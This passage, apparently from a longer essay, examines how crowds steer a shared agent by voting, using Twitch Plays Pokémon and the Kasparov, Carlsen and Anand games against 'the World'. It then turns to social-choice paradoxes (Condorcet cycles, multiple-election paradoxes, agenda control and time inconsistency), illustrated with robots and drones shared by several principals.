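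If the software let each vote stand until the voter changed it, democrats could play without losing control of the mode. But low turnout among anarchists could no longer help democrats pass the threshold, and with 66% support they might never have started democracy mode.

The counts of people also don't show how often each person voted. Kirwan's daily figures add up to about 2.20 million messages for democracy and 2.04 million for anarchy. Democracy had almost twice as many exclusive supporters as anarchy but only about 52% of the messages, probably because anarchists voted more often. Aleta and Moreno found that people who voted on the mode only once leaned strongly toward democracy. When they recalculated the meter without those people, it hardly changed, so the result at any given moment depended mostly on players who voted repeatedly.

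Few people switched between anarchy and democracy. The share switching from anarchy to democracy was always below 5%, and switches the other way came in bursts just after the crowd got through a difficult area. BioMed Central's *What ‘Twitch Plays Pokémon’ tells us about crowd behavior* reports that members of both camps would stop voting rather than publicly change their opinion.

Democrats learned to defend their mode. On day eight, the character entered the safari zone, which it had to leave after 500 steps. As usual, the democrats stopped voting, and the meter began to fall. This time they went back to voting and kept control. A few minutes later, the number of votes fell again, but the meter barely moved. Aleta and Moreno think the anarchists had probably accepted that they needed democracy mode to get through.

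### Players who liked the chaos

Twitch Plays Pokémon is a poor test of whether voting works, because the players voted on so few of the character's moves. Comparing speed in the two modes would also be biased against voting, since the crowd mostly used it in the hardest places. Lesniak and Maistro say democracy mode made the character slower and more cautious but able to get past the most difficult challenges. The maze is consistent with this, though progress was slow even with voting. The crowd finished it more than 40 hours after arriving, about half a day after the second vote began.

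Not all the players wanted to finish as quickly as possible. Kirwan argues that many wanted to win under the original rule, and that winning any other way would have spoiled the achievement. For these players, democracy mode changed the goal rather than offering a better way to reach it. Aleta and Moreno suggest that people may also have enjoyed seeing the game respond constantly to the crowd, even when it didn't do what they had asked. Democracy mode gave the crowd more control, but players had to wait several seconds for anything to happen.

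Frustration is part of what people enjoy in some games, so even serious mistakes may have added to the appeal. On day ten, the crowd tried to add a powerful Pokémon to its team and accidentally released twelve others, including some of its strongest. Players called it Bloody Sunday. Aleta and Moreno measured the frustration by counting how many o's people typed in "no". The average rose that day and stayed high until the end.

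Earlier the same day, Kirwan reports, the streamer Destiny had tried to cause a similar loss on purpose by asking fans to vote for democracy mode and then use it to release the crowd's best Pokémon. Destiny and the fans gave up after four hours. The plan required winning the supermajority vote for democracy and then a series of plurality votes on which buttons to press. Kirwan suggests that their failure may show either how hard it was to organize the crowd or how well anarchy protected it from manipulation.

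The "start9" protests continued whenever the game entered democracy mode. Ten days after the first protest, fewer than 10% of the protesters had taken part in it. Aleta and Moreno attribute this to newcomers learning how anarchists were supposed to behave by watching others. Under anarchy, the same people might have seen anyone who stalled the game as a saboteur.

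## Chess games between a champion and a voting public

Several chess champions have played a single game against "the World", a team that anyone can join and that chooses each move by vote. Voters have about a day per move and know the exact position, whereas viewers of Twitch Plays Pokémon had seconds to choose an action and saw the result late. Nearly all the chess voters want the same outcome, and computers can now check how good each move was. These games are therefore the best evidence on whether a group voting on one step at a time can sustain a long plan, since a chess plan may take twenty moves to work and one careless vote can ruin it.

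In the first well-known attempt, in 1996, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a voting public. Three years later, Microsoft arranged a game against Garry Kasparov, the world's top player, and gave the voters coaches and a bulletin board for discussion.

### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov's game against the World began on June 21, 1999. Kasparov played White, each side had about a day per move, and a plurality vote decided the World's moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000 per move. Microsoft's own figure, given in Salon's *Microsoft chess*, is 6,000 to 10,000. About 50,000 people voted at least once, so a typical vote drew between a tenth and a fifth of them.

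The four coaches, Etienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, were aged 14 to 19. They were strong players, but well below Kasparov's level, and each independently recommended a move. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest, perhaps 250 to 500 people, used the bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars did most of the deep analysis.

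These analysts could not win a vote by themselves, because the board's readers could have supplied at most a tenth of the votes even if they had all backed the same move. They needed a coach to pass their conclusions on to the other voters, but Microsoft had set up no link between the board and the coaches.

Krush, who was 15 and the US women's champion, became that link. In an essay on the game, Nielsen writes that most of the experts ignored the discussion board, while Krush collected its best ideas and exchanged analysis with stronger players. She also kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the replies to each, and the arguments for and against them. The tree kept people from studying the same bad idea twice and gave voters reasons for the move she recommended.

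The tree was also part of a policy, since it set out what the World should do after each of Kasparov's likely replies. Because the plan was written down where everyone could find it, different people could vote on different days and still follow it.

At move 10, Krush proposed a queen move that nobody had played in that position in any recorded game. It won 53% of the vote and made her the team's unofficial leader. By Bean's count in *Chess Dispute*, the World played her recommendation on 53 of the first 57 moves. At moves 18 and 26, the other three coaches agreed on a different move, and the public still chose hers. The vote at move 26 was 42.61% to 42.14%, a margin of about 24 votes with 5,000 voters.

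The team planned well ahead. It expected an endgame with several queens on the board, so it requested and received a complete computer analysis of positions with two queens on each side. The team's analysts recall in Krush, Regan and Hodges' *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame* that during September they worked out how to answer the queen move Kasparov later made at move 51. But Kasparov could read the World's public discussion, and according to Nielsen he did so extensively.

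### How the World lost

After 50 moves, each side had a king and a queen. The World had two pawns and Kasparov had one, but his was closer to becoming another queen. With best play by both sides, the game would have been a draw.

The analysts wanted to answer Kasparov's 51st move by putting the king in the corner. The public narrowly chose a pawn move instead, rejecting Krush's advice for the first time since move 6. At move 52 the bulletin board again agreed with Krush, but two other coaches recommended a different king move, and the moderator, grandmaster Danny King, also opposed her choice. Krush and colleagues say that working out the case for it took about 36 hours and that some of the analysis arrived only during the vote. Most voters never read the board and had little chance of seeing the analysis, and her move lost by a small margin.

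Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, says the game exposed the weakness of the voting system when the mass of voters ignored the best advice at a key moment. These two votes made the World's defense harder but did not lose the game. Krush and colleagues later argued that the move-52 choice should have lost, but Kasparov did not play the replies they thought would win. Complete computer tables of seven-piece endgames have since shown that the position was still a draw.

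The World made its losing mistake at move 54, when it gave up a pawn to free its queen. The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) notes that modern computers find a draw with a queen move instead. Krush had recommended the pawn move, and this time the public followed her. The other three coaches had suggested two different queen moves, either of which would have drawn the game.

| Move | Bulletin board's choice | Winner of the vote | Consequence |
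|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King to a1 | Pawn to b5 | Still a draw, but harder to hold |
| 52 | King to c1 | King to b2 | Still a draw, but harder to hold |
| 54 | Pawn to b4 | Pawn to b4 | Lost if Kasparov played perfectly |
| 58 | Queen to f5 | Queen to e4 | Already lost, and now lost quickly |
| 59 | Queen to e1, in protest | Queen to e1 | Microsoft annulled the vote |

At move 58, the organizers failed to post Krush's recommendation during the vote. Because of an email delay, Kasparov's move reached her after she had gone to bed, and she had school tests the next morning. According to Bean, she sent her recommendation at 12:20 p.m. Pacific time, but Microsoft said that it received the email after 4 p.m., when it generally had no staff to update the site. Throughout the vote, the page displayed a notice that her recommendation would appear shortly. Two of the other coaches backed a move that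 people on the bulletin board had already shown to be losing, and that move won the vote by 49% to 44%.

Bean is sure that the public would have chosen Krush's move if Microsoft had posted it. That is likely, given the narrow margin, but voters had rejected her advice twice in the previous week or two. Her move would still have lost against perfect play, though it might have saved the game in practice. Marko and Haworth calculate that Kasparov could have forced checkmate after move 54, but it might have taken him until move 137. Even when he analysed the game just afterwards, he did not find the way to win.

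Angry members of the message board then campaigned for a move that gave away the queen, the closest they could come to resigning because the ballot had no option to resign. Like the "start9" protesters in Twitch Plays Pokémon, they used a vote on the next action to protest how the organizers were running the event. The move won 66.27% of the vote. Microsoft deleted every vote for it, citing ballot stuffing, and played a different move. The World resigned after move 62.

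Haworth and Marko, who had volunteered as the team's editor, blame most of the trouble on poor planning and communication. Microsoft published no rules of play and had no substitutes for absent coaches. After move 10 it also asked the coaches not to coordinate, which made their advice more varied but made splits like the one at move 52 more likely. When the coaches split, voters who couldn't judge the moves themselves had little to go on except how many coaches backed each move.

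### Ballot stuffing

After the vote at move 51, someone using the name Jose Unodos claimed to have rigged it by voting repeatedly with different email addresses. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later, Martin Sims, a bulletin board member from New Zealand, disproved this by casting about 250 votes for giving away the queen. No serious player would choose that move, yet it received about 5% of the vote.

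Krush and colleagues point out that this share was larger than the winning margin at move 51. One person could have decided that vote, although this doesn't prove that anyone did. Other votes would have been even easier to swing. The margin was about 24 votes at move 26, a tenth of what Sims cast alone, and about 29 at move 36. Sims's votes stood out because the move was absurd, but the same number of false votes for a reasonable move would have looked like ordinary disagreement.

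Microsoft responded by limiting the vote to Windows users. This shut out honest voters with other computers but did not stop Windows users from opening several accounts. Readers of Bean's article discussed allowing one vote per internet address, but many home users got a new address each time they connected. One reader's 300 colleagues shared a single company address, so only one of them could have voted.

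An open vote has this problem whenever people can create new identities for free. DAOs avoid it by counting tokens instead of people, but people can then buy tokens and votes. Chess.com, which hosted the later games, requires accounts, and its guide *Fair Play on Chess.com* forbids playing with more than one.

### Carlsen versus the World

More than 143,000 people signed up to play as a team against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a game that took place in April and May 2025 and ended in a draw. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, according to the Associated Press' *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*. They played Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*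 (2025) reports that each side had 24 hours per move. Five coaches advised the public's team.

TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 a move, or 11% of the final number of sign-ups. About 100,000 people had signed up when the game began, so the average share of members voting was probably somewhat higher but cannot have been much above 16%. Members also wrote more than 30,000 forum comments.

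The World almost lost a piece at move 5. Carlsen had left a knight where a bishop could attack it, and 35% of voters chose the attack, overlooking a reply that would have won Carlsen a piece. A safe exchange of knights won by only 700 votes, or about four percentage points at average turnout. Three people voting as often as Sims had could have reversed the result.

Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, described the voting in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, which he wrote under the screen name Fischwitsch. The bishop move led at first, but people discussed it and changed the result before the vote closed. At move 8, a pawn move that the coaches thought would create a lasting weakness took an early lead, and discussion again changed the result, by about 600 votes. Mattson encouraged the team to agree first on which moves to avoid. Members who opposed the pawn move then agreed on one alternative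 to avoid splitting their votes.

At move 12, discussion failed to stop the same kind of pawn move, which won more votes than the next two choices combined despite the coaches' warnings. Mattson thought it was a serious mistake. Carlsen was happy to see it at first but later realized that it was good. Ignoring the coaches did not hurt the crowd, though many voters may have chosen the move simply because it immediately attacked Carlsen's queen.

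After that, the team began discussing Carlsen's likely moves in advance and agreeing on replies. Members could then vote for the agreed reply as soon as voting opened, hoping its early lead would attract other voters. The coaches had seen bad moves with early leads gather support, and they now used the same tendency to help good moves. In terms of the Condorcet jury theorem, this made the votes less independent but better informed. The method works only when the organized group is right, and a bloc with worse intentions could also use it.

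### A quick defeat with similar help

Coaches and discussion do not guarantee that the public will play well. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat 68,969 people on Chess.com in 24 moves, as Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. The public's team had four coaches, who provided analysis and commentary throughout the game, according to Pinhata in *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game*.

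The Spectator credits Anand with choosing a confusing opening in which the World could easily go wrong. At move 14 the World used its queen to take a pawn. The move also defended one pawn and attacked another, so it looked excellent, but it let Anand start a decisive attack on the king. The game ended in checkmate.

Chess.com members had done better against Anand once before. In *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, Rensch describes how more than 5,000 of them drew with him, though he was playing 19 other opponents at the same time. With so few games, it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the coaching and how much on the kind of position. Carlsen said that the World had played normal, sound moves but had not been very enterprising, which left fewer chances for a tempting blunder. Even so, the World could have lost that game quickly too if about 350 voters had voted differently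 at move 5.

### Computer help

In 1999 both sides used chess programs openly. Some of the World's supporters formed a computer team, and Kasparov used Deep Junior. The programs of the time evaluated the final endgame poorly. Krush and colleagues found that several rated the king move that won the vote at move 52 slightly above the alternatives, and suspected that some people had trusted the programs too much.

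Modern chess programs can beat any human, so unrestricted computer help would have made the 2025 vote almost meaningless. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* forbids automated analysis of games in progress and any resource that shows the best move. Under an older guide, *Site Playing Rules*, the ban on chess programs explicitly covers vote chess, though team members are expected to discuss their moves. The site closes accounts for using a program in rated games, but a ban is hard to enforce in a vote because someone can consult a program privately, then argue for its move on the forum as their own.

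Most voters seem to have followed the rule, or at least not to have checked their moves carefully. More than a third chose a bishop move at move 5 that any modern program would have immediately shown to lose a piece. But this is little evidence of whether the few people whose analysis the others followed also kept to the rule. If some of them used a program, the draw would be weaker evidence of what a crowd can do.

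### Were a few experts really playing?

Kasparov said that his real opponent was the company that managed Krush. One voter, commenting on Nielsen's essay, recalled that by move 18 the other coaches' suggestions hardly seemed worth reading, because it was so clear whose advice would win the vote. On this view, Kasparov was playing a small team of experts, and the thousands of votes had little influence on the game.

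Another reader of the essay explained how a few experts can prevail without a majority. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves. Suppose 2,500 of 5,000 voters know nothing about chess and choose at random, while the other 2,500 divide evenly between two moves that coaches recommend. Each legal move gets about 83 random votes, but the recommended moves get another 1,250 each, so one of them is almost certain to win.

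The calculation works only if bad votes are spread across many different moves. But many people often make the same mistake for the same reason, as with the bishop move in the Carlsen game. Discussion mattered there because it broke up a large group of voters making that mistake.

There is also good evidence that people other than the coaches contributed to the plan. Marko and Haworth credit several unofficial analysts with ideas that kept the World from losing before move 40. The defense that Krush recommended at move 52 came largely from Carter Mobley, a member of the bulletin board. Stronger players than Krush sent her their ideas because she was most likely to get them played. She could not choose a move herself, and she kept her influence only as long as people voted for her recommendations.

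Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the reach of any one member. In the Kasparov game, the work on the bulletin board supports this much more than the vote does. The public rejected Krush's advice four times, and the two rejections that mattered most made the World's position harder to defend. At move 54 the public followed her advice and lost, although the other coaches had all suggested moves that would have drawn. A small committee using the same analysis might have done just as well. The slow pace also helped the World. One experienced player who commented on Nielsen's essay found that much weaker opponents become hard to beat when they have a day for each move.

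For most of a chess game, voters mainly approve a plan that experts have made. They can reject it, as they did at move 12 of the Carlsen game, but they seldom propose a better one. This arrangement is reasonable when everyone wants the same result, because the experts' greater influence affects only how the group pursues it.

At the end of the Carlsen game, the World's players no longer all wanted the same thing. They could force a draw by repeating the position a third time, or play on and risk losing. The Associated Press found that some players in the chat wanted to secure the draw, while others wanted to continue because they thought they would never have another chance to play Carlsen. The coaches could estimate the risk of playing on, but not how much a longer game was worth to each player. Pastor reports in *Magnus Carlsen Is the Greatest Chess Player in History* that the majority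 chose the draw, which also ended the game for those who wanted to continue.

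## How majority votes on single steps add up to a plan nobody wants

The World's chess team could keep to one plan because nearly everyone on it wanted the same result. When principals want different things, a series of majority votes can add up to a plan that none of them would have chosen. This can happen even if everyone votes every time, knows all the facts and never changes their mind.

### Three purchases with money for two

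Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a household robot that has $200 to spend on its own equipment. A camera, a battery and a gripper cost $100 each. Ana wants the camera and the battery, Ben wants the battery and the gripper, and Chloe wants the camera and the gripper. All three consider overdrawing the account the worst outcome. They vote on each purchase separately, and each votes for the two items they want.

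| Purchase | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| Battery | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2–1 |
| Gripper | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2–1 |

The robot buys all three items and overdraws the account by $100. A majority voted for each purchase, but nobody voted to buy all three.

In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) describe how the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose, and can even be the exact opposite of the most popular one. Suppose eleven people vote on four proposals. Three of them reject all four. The other eight each reject one proposal and accept the other three, with two people rejecting each proposal. Every proposal passes 6 to 5, although rejecting all four was the most common ballot.

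Brams and colleagues explain the result with a points system that always picks the same winner as voting question by question. For each voter, a combination gains one point for every answer that matches theirs and loses one for every answer that differs. Buying everything matches each principal on two answers out of three, so it gets one point from each, or three in total. Ana's favorite pair gets three points from Ana but loses one each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of one. The points depend only on how many answers match, not on the fact that a third purchase spoils the other two.

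A voter's preferences are separable if their preferred answer to each question doesn't depend on how the other questions turn out. Ana's are nonseparable, because she wants the battery only if the robot can still afford it. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows with a mathematical model that concern about total cost can make preferences nonseparable. An agent with limited money, battery charge or time will therefore tend to face decisions that depend on each other.

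Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, meaning that what they want on one issue depends on the outcome of another, majority rule can pick an outcome that would lose a head-to-head vote against every alternative. It can even pick one that every voter ranks last. The overdrawn account is an example of both.

Voters who see the danger may overcorrect. If Ana votes only for the camera, Ben only for the battery and Chloe only for the gripper, every purchase fails 2 to 1 and the robot buys nothing. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) calls this kind of difficulty an exposure problem. The best vote on one issue depends on how the others turn out, and people who vote on everything at once don't know how the others will turn out.

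Voting on one purchase at a time, and announcing each result before the next vote, removes this uncertainty. The camera passes, and then the battery does. The money is now gone, so all three principals vote against the gripper. Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting and vote trading both prevent outcomes that everyone ranks last. They add that both are easier in a legislature than in a referendum.

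Ana gets what she wanted, but only because the gripper came last. If the battery had come last, Chloe would have got her favorite pair, and if the camera had come last, Ben would have got his. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore choose the winner without voting, which is a form of agenda power. A vote on whole pairs would also prevent the overdraft, though here it would end in a three-way tie.

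Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in records of about 1.8 million ballots that voters in Los Angeles County cast in 1990. The ballot had 28 statewide propositions, and not one voter had chosen the combination that won in the county. But 28 propositions allow more than 268 million combinations, so three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a better test. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. Similarly, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, but only 18% of members voted for both.

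These figures don't show that people disliked the results. A voter who wanted all three bonds may have been content with two, and ballots don't record how voters ranked the combinations they didn't choose. The harm is clear only when the decisions depend on each other, as the robot's purchases do. The key presses in Legion's spreadsheet task were similarly linked, and no crowd completed that task by voting.

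### Moving in a circle

Now suppose the robot can wait in one of three rooms, X, Y or Z. Ana ranks them X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Chloe ranks them Z, X, Y. The robot starts in X. Ben and Chloe both prefer Z to X, so they vote to send it to Z. Ana and Ben both prefer Y to Z, so they vote to send it to Y. Ana and Chloe both prefer X to Y, so they vote to send it back to X, and the same three votes can repeat indefinitely.

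This is the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet described in the same 1785 work as the jury theorem. Each principal has a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers Z to X, Y to Z, and X to Y. In one full circle, the robot moves twice to an option one place higher in each principal's ranking and once to an option two places lower. It ends up where it began, with less charge.

The cycle can end if the principals take into account the charge the robot uses to move. Each move gains its two supporters only one place in their rankings, so if either of them thinks a better room isn't worth the charge, the robot stays put. It then stays in whichever room it was in when the charge became too high. An agent that needs little charge to change direction can keep cycling. Being able to reverse a decision quickly makes step votes good for correcting mistakes, but it also makes it easier for the agent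 to go around in circles.

A Condorcet cycle needs at least three options, so it cannot explain why Twitch Plays Pokémon kept switching between its two modes.

Brams and colleagues proved that the Condorcet paradox is a special case of the paradox in the shopping example. If the three principals are asked whether they prefer Z to X, Y to Z, and X to Y, a majority answers yes to each question, but nobody with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three.

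A legislature usually stops a cycle by voting in a fixed order and then ending the debate, so the order decides the result. If the principals first choose between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. The last room to enter the voting wins if everyone votes sincerely.

A likely example comes from 1846, when the US House debated giving President Polk $2 million for negotiations with Mexico. An amendment called the Wilmot Proviso would have banned slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of how 172 members ranked the three possible outcomes. Members preferred the money with the ban to the money without it by 93 to 79, and doing nothing to the money with the ban by 107 to 65. But about three-quarters preferred the money without the ban to doing nothing. The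 reconstruction rests on guesses about what groups of members wanted, so the exact margins are uncertain.

For three voters and three options, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings, or 5.6%, if every ranking is equally likely. At that rate, an agent that faced fifty unrelated choices would have about a 94% chance of meeting at least one cycle. Real voters' rankings are usually more alike than random ones, which lowers the risk, although it could be higher in sharply divided groups.

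### How far an agenda setter can lead the agent

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles can give an agenda setter almost unlimited power. Suppose the options fill a space with two or more dimensions, such as all the points in a field. Each voter has an ideal point and always votes for whichever option is closer to it, and every option loses to at least one other. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, including options that everyone considers terrible.

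An example with three principals who share a drone shows how this works. Ana wants it to hover over (0, 0), Ben over (40, 0) and Chloe over (0, 40), all in meters. The drone starts at (10, 10), and the agenda setter proposes four new positions, one after another.

| Drone's position | Distance from Ana's point | Distance from Ben's point | Distance from Chloe's point | Who votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
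| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | Starting position |
| (29, 29) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Chloe |
| (29, −28) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ana and Ben |
| (67, 10) | 67.7 | 28.8 | 73.4 | Ben and Chloe |
| (−66, 10) | 66.8 | 106.5 | 72.5 | Ana and Chloe |

Every move brings the drone slightly closer to two principals and usually takes it much farther from the third. After four votes, it is more than twice as far from each of the three as it was at the start. If the agenda setter keeps proposing moves, the drone can end up any distance away.

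McKelvey's condition that every option can lose is easy to meet. With three principals in a field, it fails only if their ideal points lie on a single line. The other assumptions are harder to meet, because the agenda setter must know what the voters want and be free to propose any position, and the voters must judge each proposal without considering what will come next. If Ben and Chloe had seen where the first vote would lead, they could have stopped the drone's journey there by giving up a gain of only 60 centimeters each.

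The danger therefore depends on who decides what goes on the ballot. The rules of chess fix the legal moves, but in a DAO somebody writes each proposal and may know a good deal about how the large token holders will vote.

### Principals who differ in patience

People who want the same thing can still disagree about how long to wait for it. Economists describe patience with a discount factor. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one period later and 81% as much if it comes two periods later.

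Suppose Ana has a discount factor of 0.5 and Ben has one of 0.9. Their agent can collect 10 units of something they both value, or wait one more period and collect 14. It chooses the option with the higher average value to the two of them. When the smaller reward is still five periods away, the averages are:

- 10 × (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2 = 3.11 for the 10 units
- 14 × (0.5⁶ + 0.9⁶) / 2 = 3.83 for the 14 units

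The agent plans to wait for the 14 units. But when the 10 units become available, they are worth 10 on average, while the 14 units are worth 14 × (0.5 + 0.9) / 2, or 9.8, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 10.

Ana always preferred the 10 and Ben always preferred the 14. But five periods ahead, Ana values any reward at about 3% of its size and Ben at about 59%, so Ben's preference dominates the average. Ana's stake grows as the rewards get closer. Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. Present bias is the tendency to become less patient as a reward gets close.

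Majority voting can produce this reversal if people vote only when they have enough at stake. If everyone always voted, the result would not change, because Ana and Ben would each vote the same way however far off the rewards were. Suppose 60 people are impatient like Ana, 50 are patient like Ben, and each votes only if the choice makes a difference of at least one unit to them. Five periods ahead, it makes a difference of 1.5 units to each patient person and 0.1 to each impatient one, so the plan to wait passes 50 to 0. When the time comes to choose, the difference is 2.6 units for each patient person and 3 for each impatient one. Everyone votes, and the group takes the smaller reward by 60 to 50.

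Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that averaging is not the only method with this problem. They assume that each person has a constant discount factor and that everyone shares the same stream of rewards. The group gives every possible stream a collective value, which has to vary smoothly with the rewards. If the members differ in patience, no method of setting these values can meet all three of the following conditions:

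- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the group does too.
- The group's choice between two streams stays the same when both are delayed equally.
- The group does more than follow a single member's preferences.

An example adapted from Jackson and Yariv shows why the group can't simply use a discount factor somewhere between its members' own. Ana now cares only about the first year, so her discount factor is 0. Ben's is 0.5. Chloe's is 1, so she values every year equally. They must choose one of three payment schedules.

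| Payments in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

First suppose that only Ana and Chloe share the agent. They both prefer the late schedule to the steady one, but if the agent used their average discount factor, 0.5, it would value the schedules as Ben does and pick the steady one.

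When all three vote, their majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Ana and Chloe prefer late to steady, Ana and Ben prefer early to late, and Ben and Chloe prefer steady to early. Ben's favorite schedule does not win, even though his patience is in the middle. Jackson and Yariv proved that such cycles are always possible when no majority shares the same discount factor, unless something restricts which schedules the group can choose.

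### Do groups really abandon their plans?

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. They asked 60 people to choose between payments for groups of three. Tokens of different colors stood for different dates, and a less patient member got less money for a "later" token. This let the experimenters set each member's discount factor exactly without making anyone wait.

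A group faced a choice between 105 tokens now and 160 tokens one period later. The later payment was worth 32 cents to a member with a discount factor of 0.2 and 144 cents to a member with a discount factor of 0.9, while the earlier payment was worth 105 cents to both. The participants then faced the same choice with both payments delayed by one period. More than a third chose the earlier payment when it was immediate but the later payment when both were delayed.

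Across three such pairs of choices, 75% of participants showed present bias and only one person was consistent. If they had all chosen at random, about one in eight would have looked consistent. Roughly a third seemed to care only about the total value to the group, while the rest also tried to avoid inequality. The experiment supports the prediction that someone who tries to serve people with different discount factors will look impatient about the present, but it did not test voting, because each participant decided alone.

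Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the experiment did not test whether people abandon their plans either. Participants only made separate choices about payments at different delays. They did not make a plan and then decide, partway through, whether to continue it.

Millner and Heal also argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends on the group weighing its members' wishes the same way at every date, which a group need not do. A group can keep to its plans if it multiplies each member's weight by their discount factor every period. In the first example, Ana and Ben start with equal weights. After five periods, Ana's share of the total weight is 0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵), or about 5%, and Ben's is about 95%. With these weights, the agent still prefers the 14 units when the 10 become available.

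Millner and Heal give an example in which taking influence away from the impatient seems reasonable. Twins, Ada and Bertha, inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who gave them equal weight again after ten years would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would say that Ada has already had her share.

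Voting on each step with one vote per person gives the planner's answer, because every principal has the same weight each time. Shifting the weights would require a record of who belonged to the group from the beginning and how patient each member was. Millner and Heal find fixed weights more realistic when different people make the decision at different times, as successive generations do. An open online crowd is similar, since many of the people who made yesterday's plan may have left.

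Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, ran the kind of test that Millner and Heal had in mind, with real waiting times. They brought 60 people to a laboratory in France for three sessions, four weeks apart. Participants chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, both alone and in groups of five. Group members told each other how they meant to vote before deciding by majority. Participants were impatient and often inconsistent when choosing alone, but the groups were patient and mostly kept to their earlier decisions.

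This is good evidence that differences in patience need not ruin a small group's plans. However, the groups' members could coordinate before each vote, an advantage that many steering systems lack. The experiment also offered only two dated payments at a time, and majority voting is least likely to go wrong between two options because a cycle needs at least three.

### When the problems shrink

Cycles disappear if the options lie along a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favorite point on the line and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. Preferences about a robot's speed are a natural example. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite speed then beats every other speed. The three rooms can't be arranged on such a line because each room was somebody's last choice, so whichever room is put in the middle,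 one principal likes both ends better.

Separable preferences remove the overdraft problem, since how much anyone wants one purchase doesn't depend on the others. But many of an agent's decisions are linked, and voters themselves then have to account for the links. Chandak and colleagues suggest that when decisions come one at a time, voters can adjust what they ask for as they see earlier results. The principals did this when they refused the gripper. They could also consider, before each vote, how it would affect what the others do later.

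In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang worked out what happens if everyone thinks ahead perfectly. In their model, a group makes a series of yes-or-no decisions by majority vote, and everyone knows the order of the decisions and all the other voters' preferences. On the last decision, people vote for the outcome they prefer. On the one before, they can predict how the last vote will go after a yes and after a no, so they are choosing between two complete outcomes. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first.

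Even these ideal voters can end up with a terrible result. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible outcomes. With at least 201 voters, it's possible that nobody ranks the winning outcome higher than seventh from the bottom, and that every voter prefers the same 969 other outcomes to it. This is consistent with Lacy and Niou's finding that sequential voting avoids outcomes that everyone ranks last. An outcome has to beat only ten particular rivals to win, one in each vote, so it can be worse for everyone than almost all the others.

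Changing the order of the decisions does not always help. With at least 2,048 voters, some combinations of preferences lead to the same outcome in every order, and every voter ranks that outcome among the bottom twelve.

Restrictions on what voters want can make the worst case much milder. Xia and colleagues measured it by taking the voter who likes the winning outcome best and asking how low even that voter might rank it. For ten decisions and enough voters, their formulas give these results:

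| Voters' preferences | Lowest possible place of the winner in its best ranking |
|---|---|
| Any preferences | 7th from the bottom |
| Separable preferences | Between 32nd and 64th from the bottom |
| Earlier decisions always matter more than all later ones together | 769th from the bottom, or 256th from the top |

In the last case, at least half the voters also rank the winner in the top half. It therefore helps to decide the most important questions first, if voters agree on which those are. A moving agent often cannot do this, because it has to choose the next corridor before it reaches the room where the important choice is.

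Voters who think ahead can even make the worst case worse. Suppose each voter's preferred answer to a question depends only on the decisions already made. If people vote honestly on each question, the worst case is the same as for separable preferences. If they vote strategically, everyone may rank the winner among the bottom ten. Xia and colleagues did not estimate how often these worst cases occur. They point out that their examples remain possible when voters are uncertain, so real crowds are not protected by knowing far less about each other than the voters in the model do.

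## Choosing a whole policy instead of single actions

Ana, Ben and Chloe overdrew their account because they voted on each purchase separately. The main theoretical alternative to voting on each step is for the principals to choose a whole policy once. The agent then carries it out without asking them again.

### One robot, two jobs

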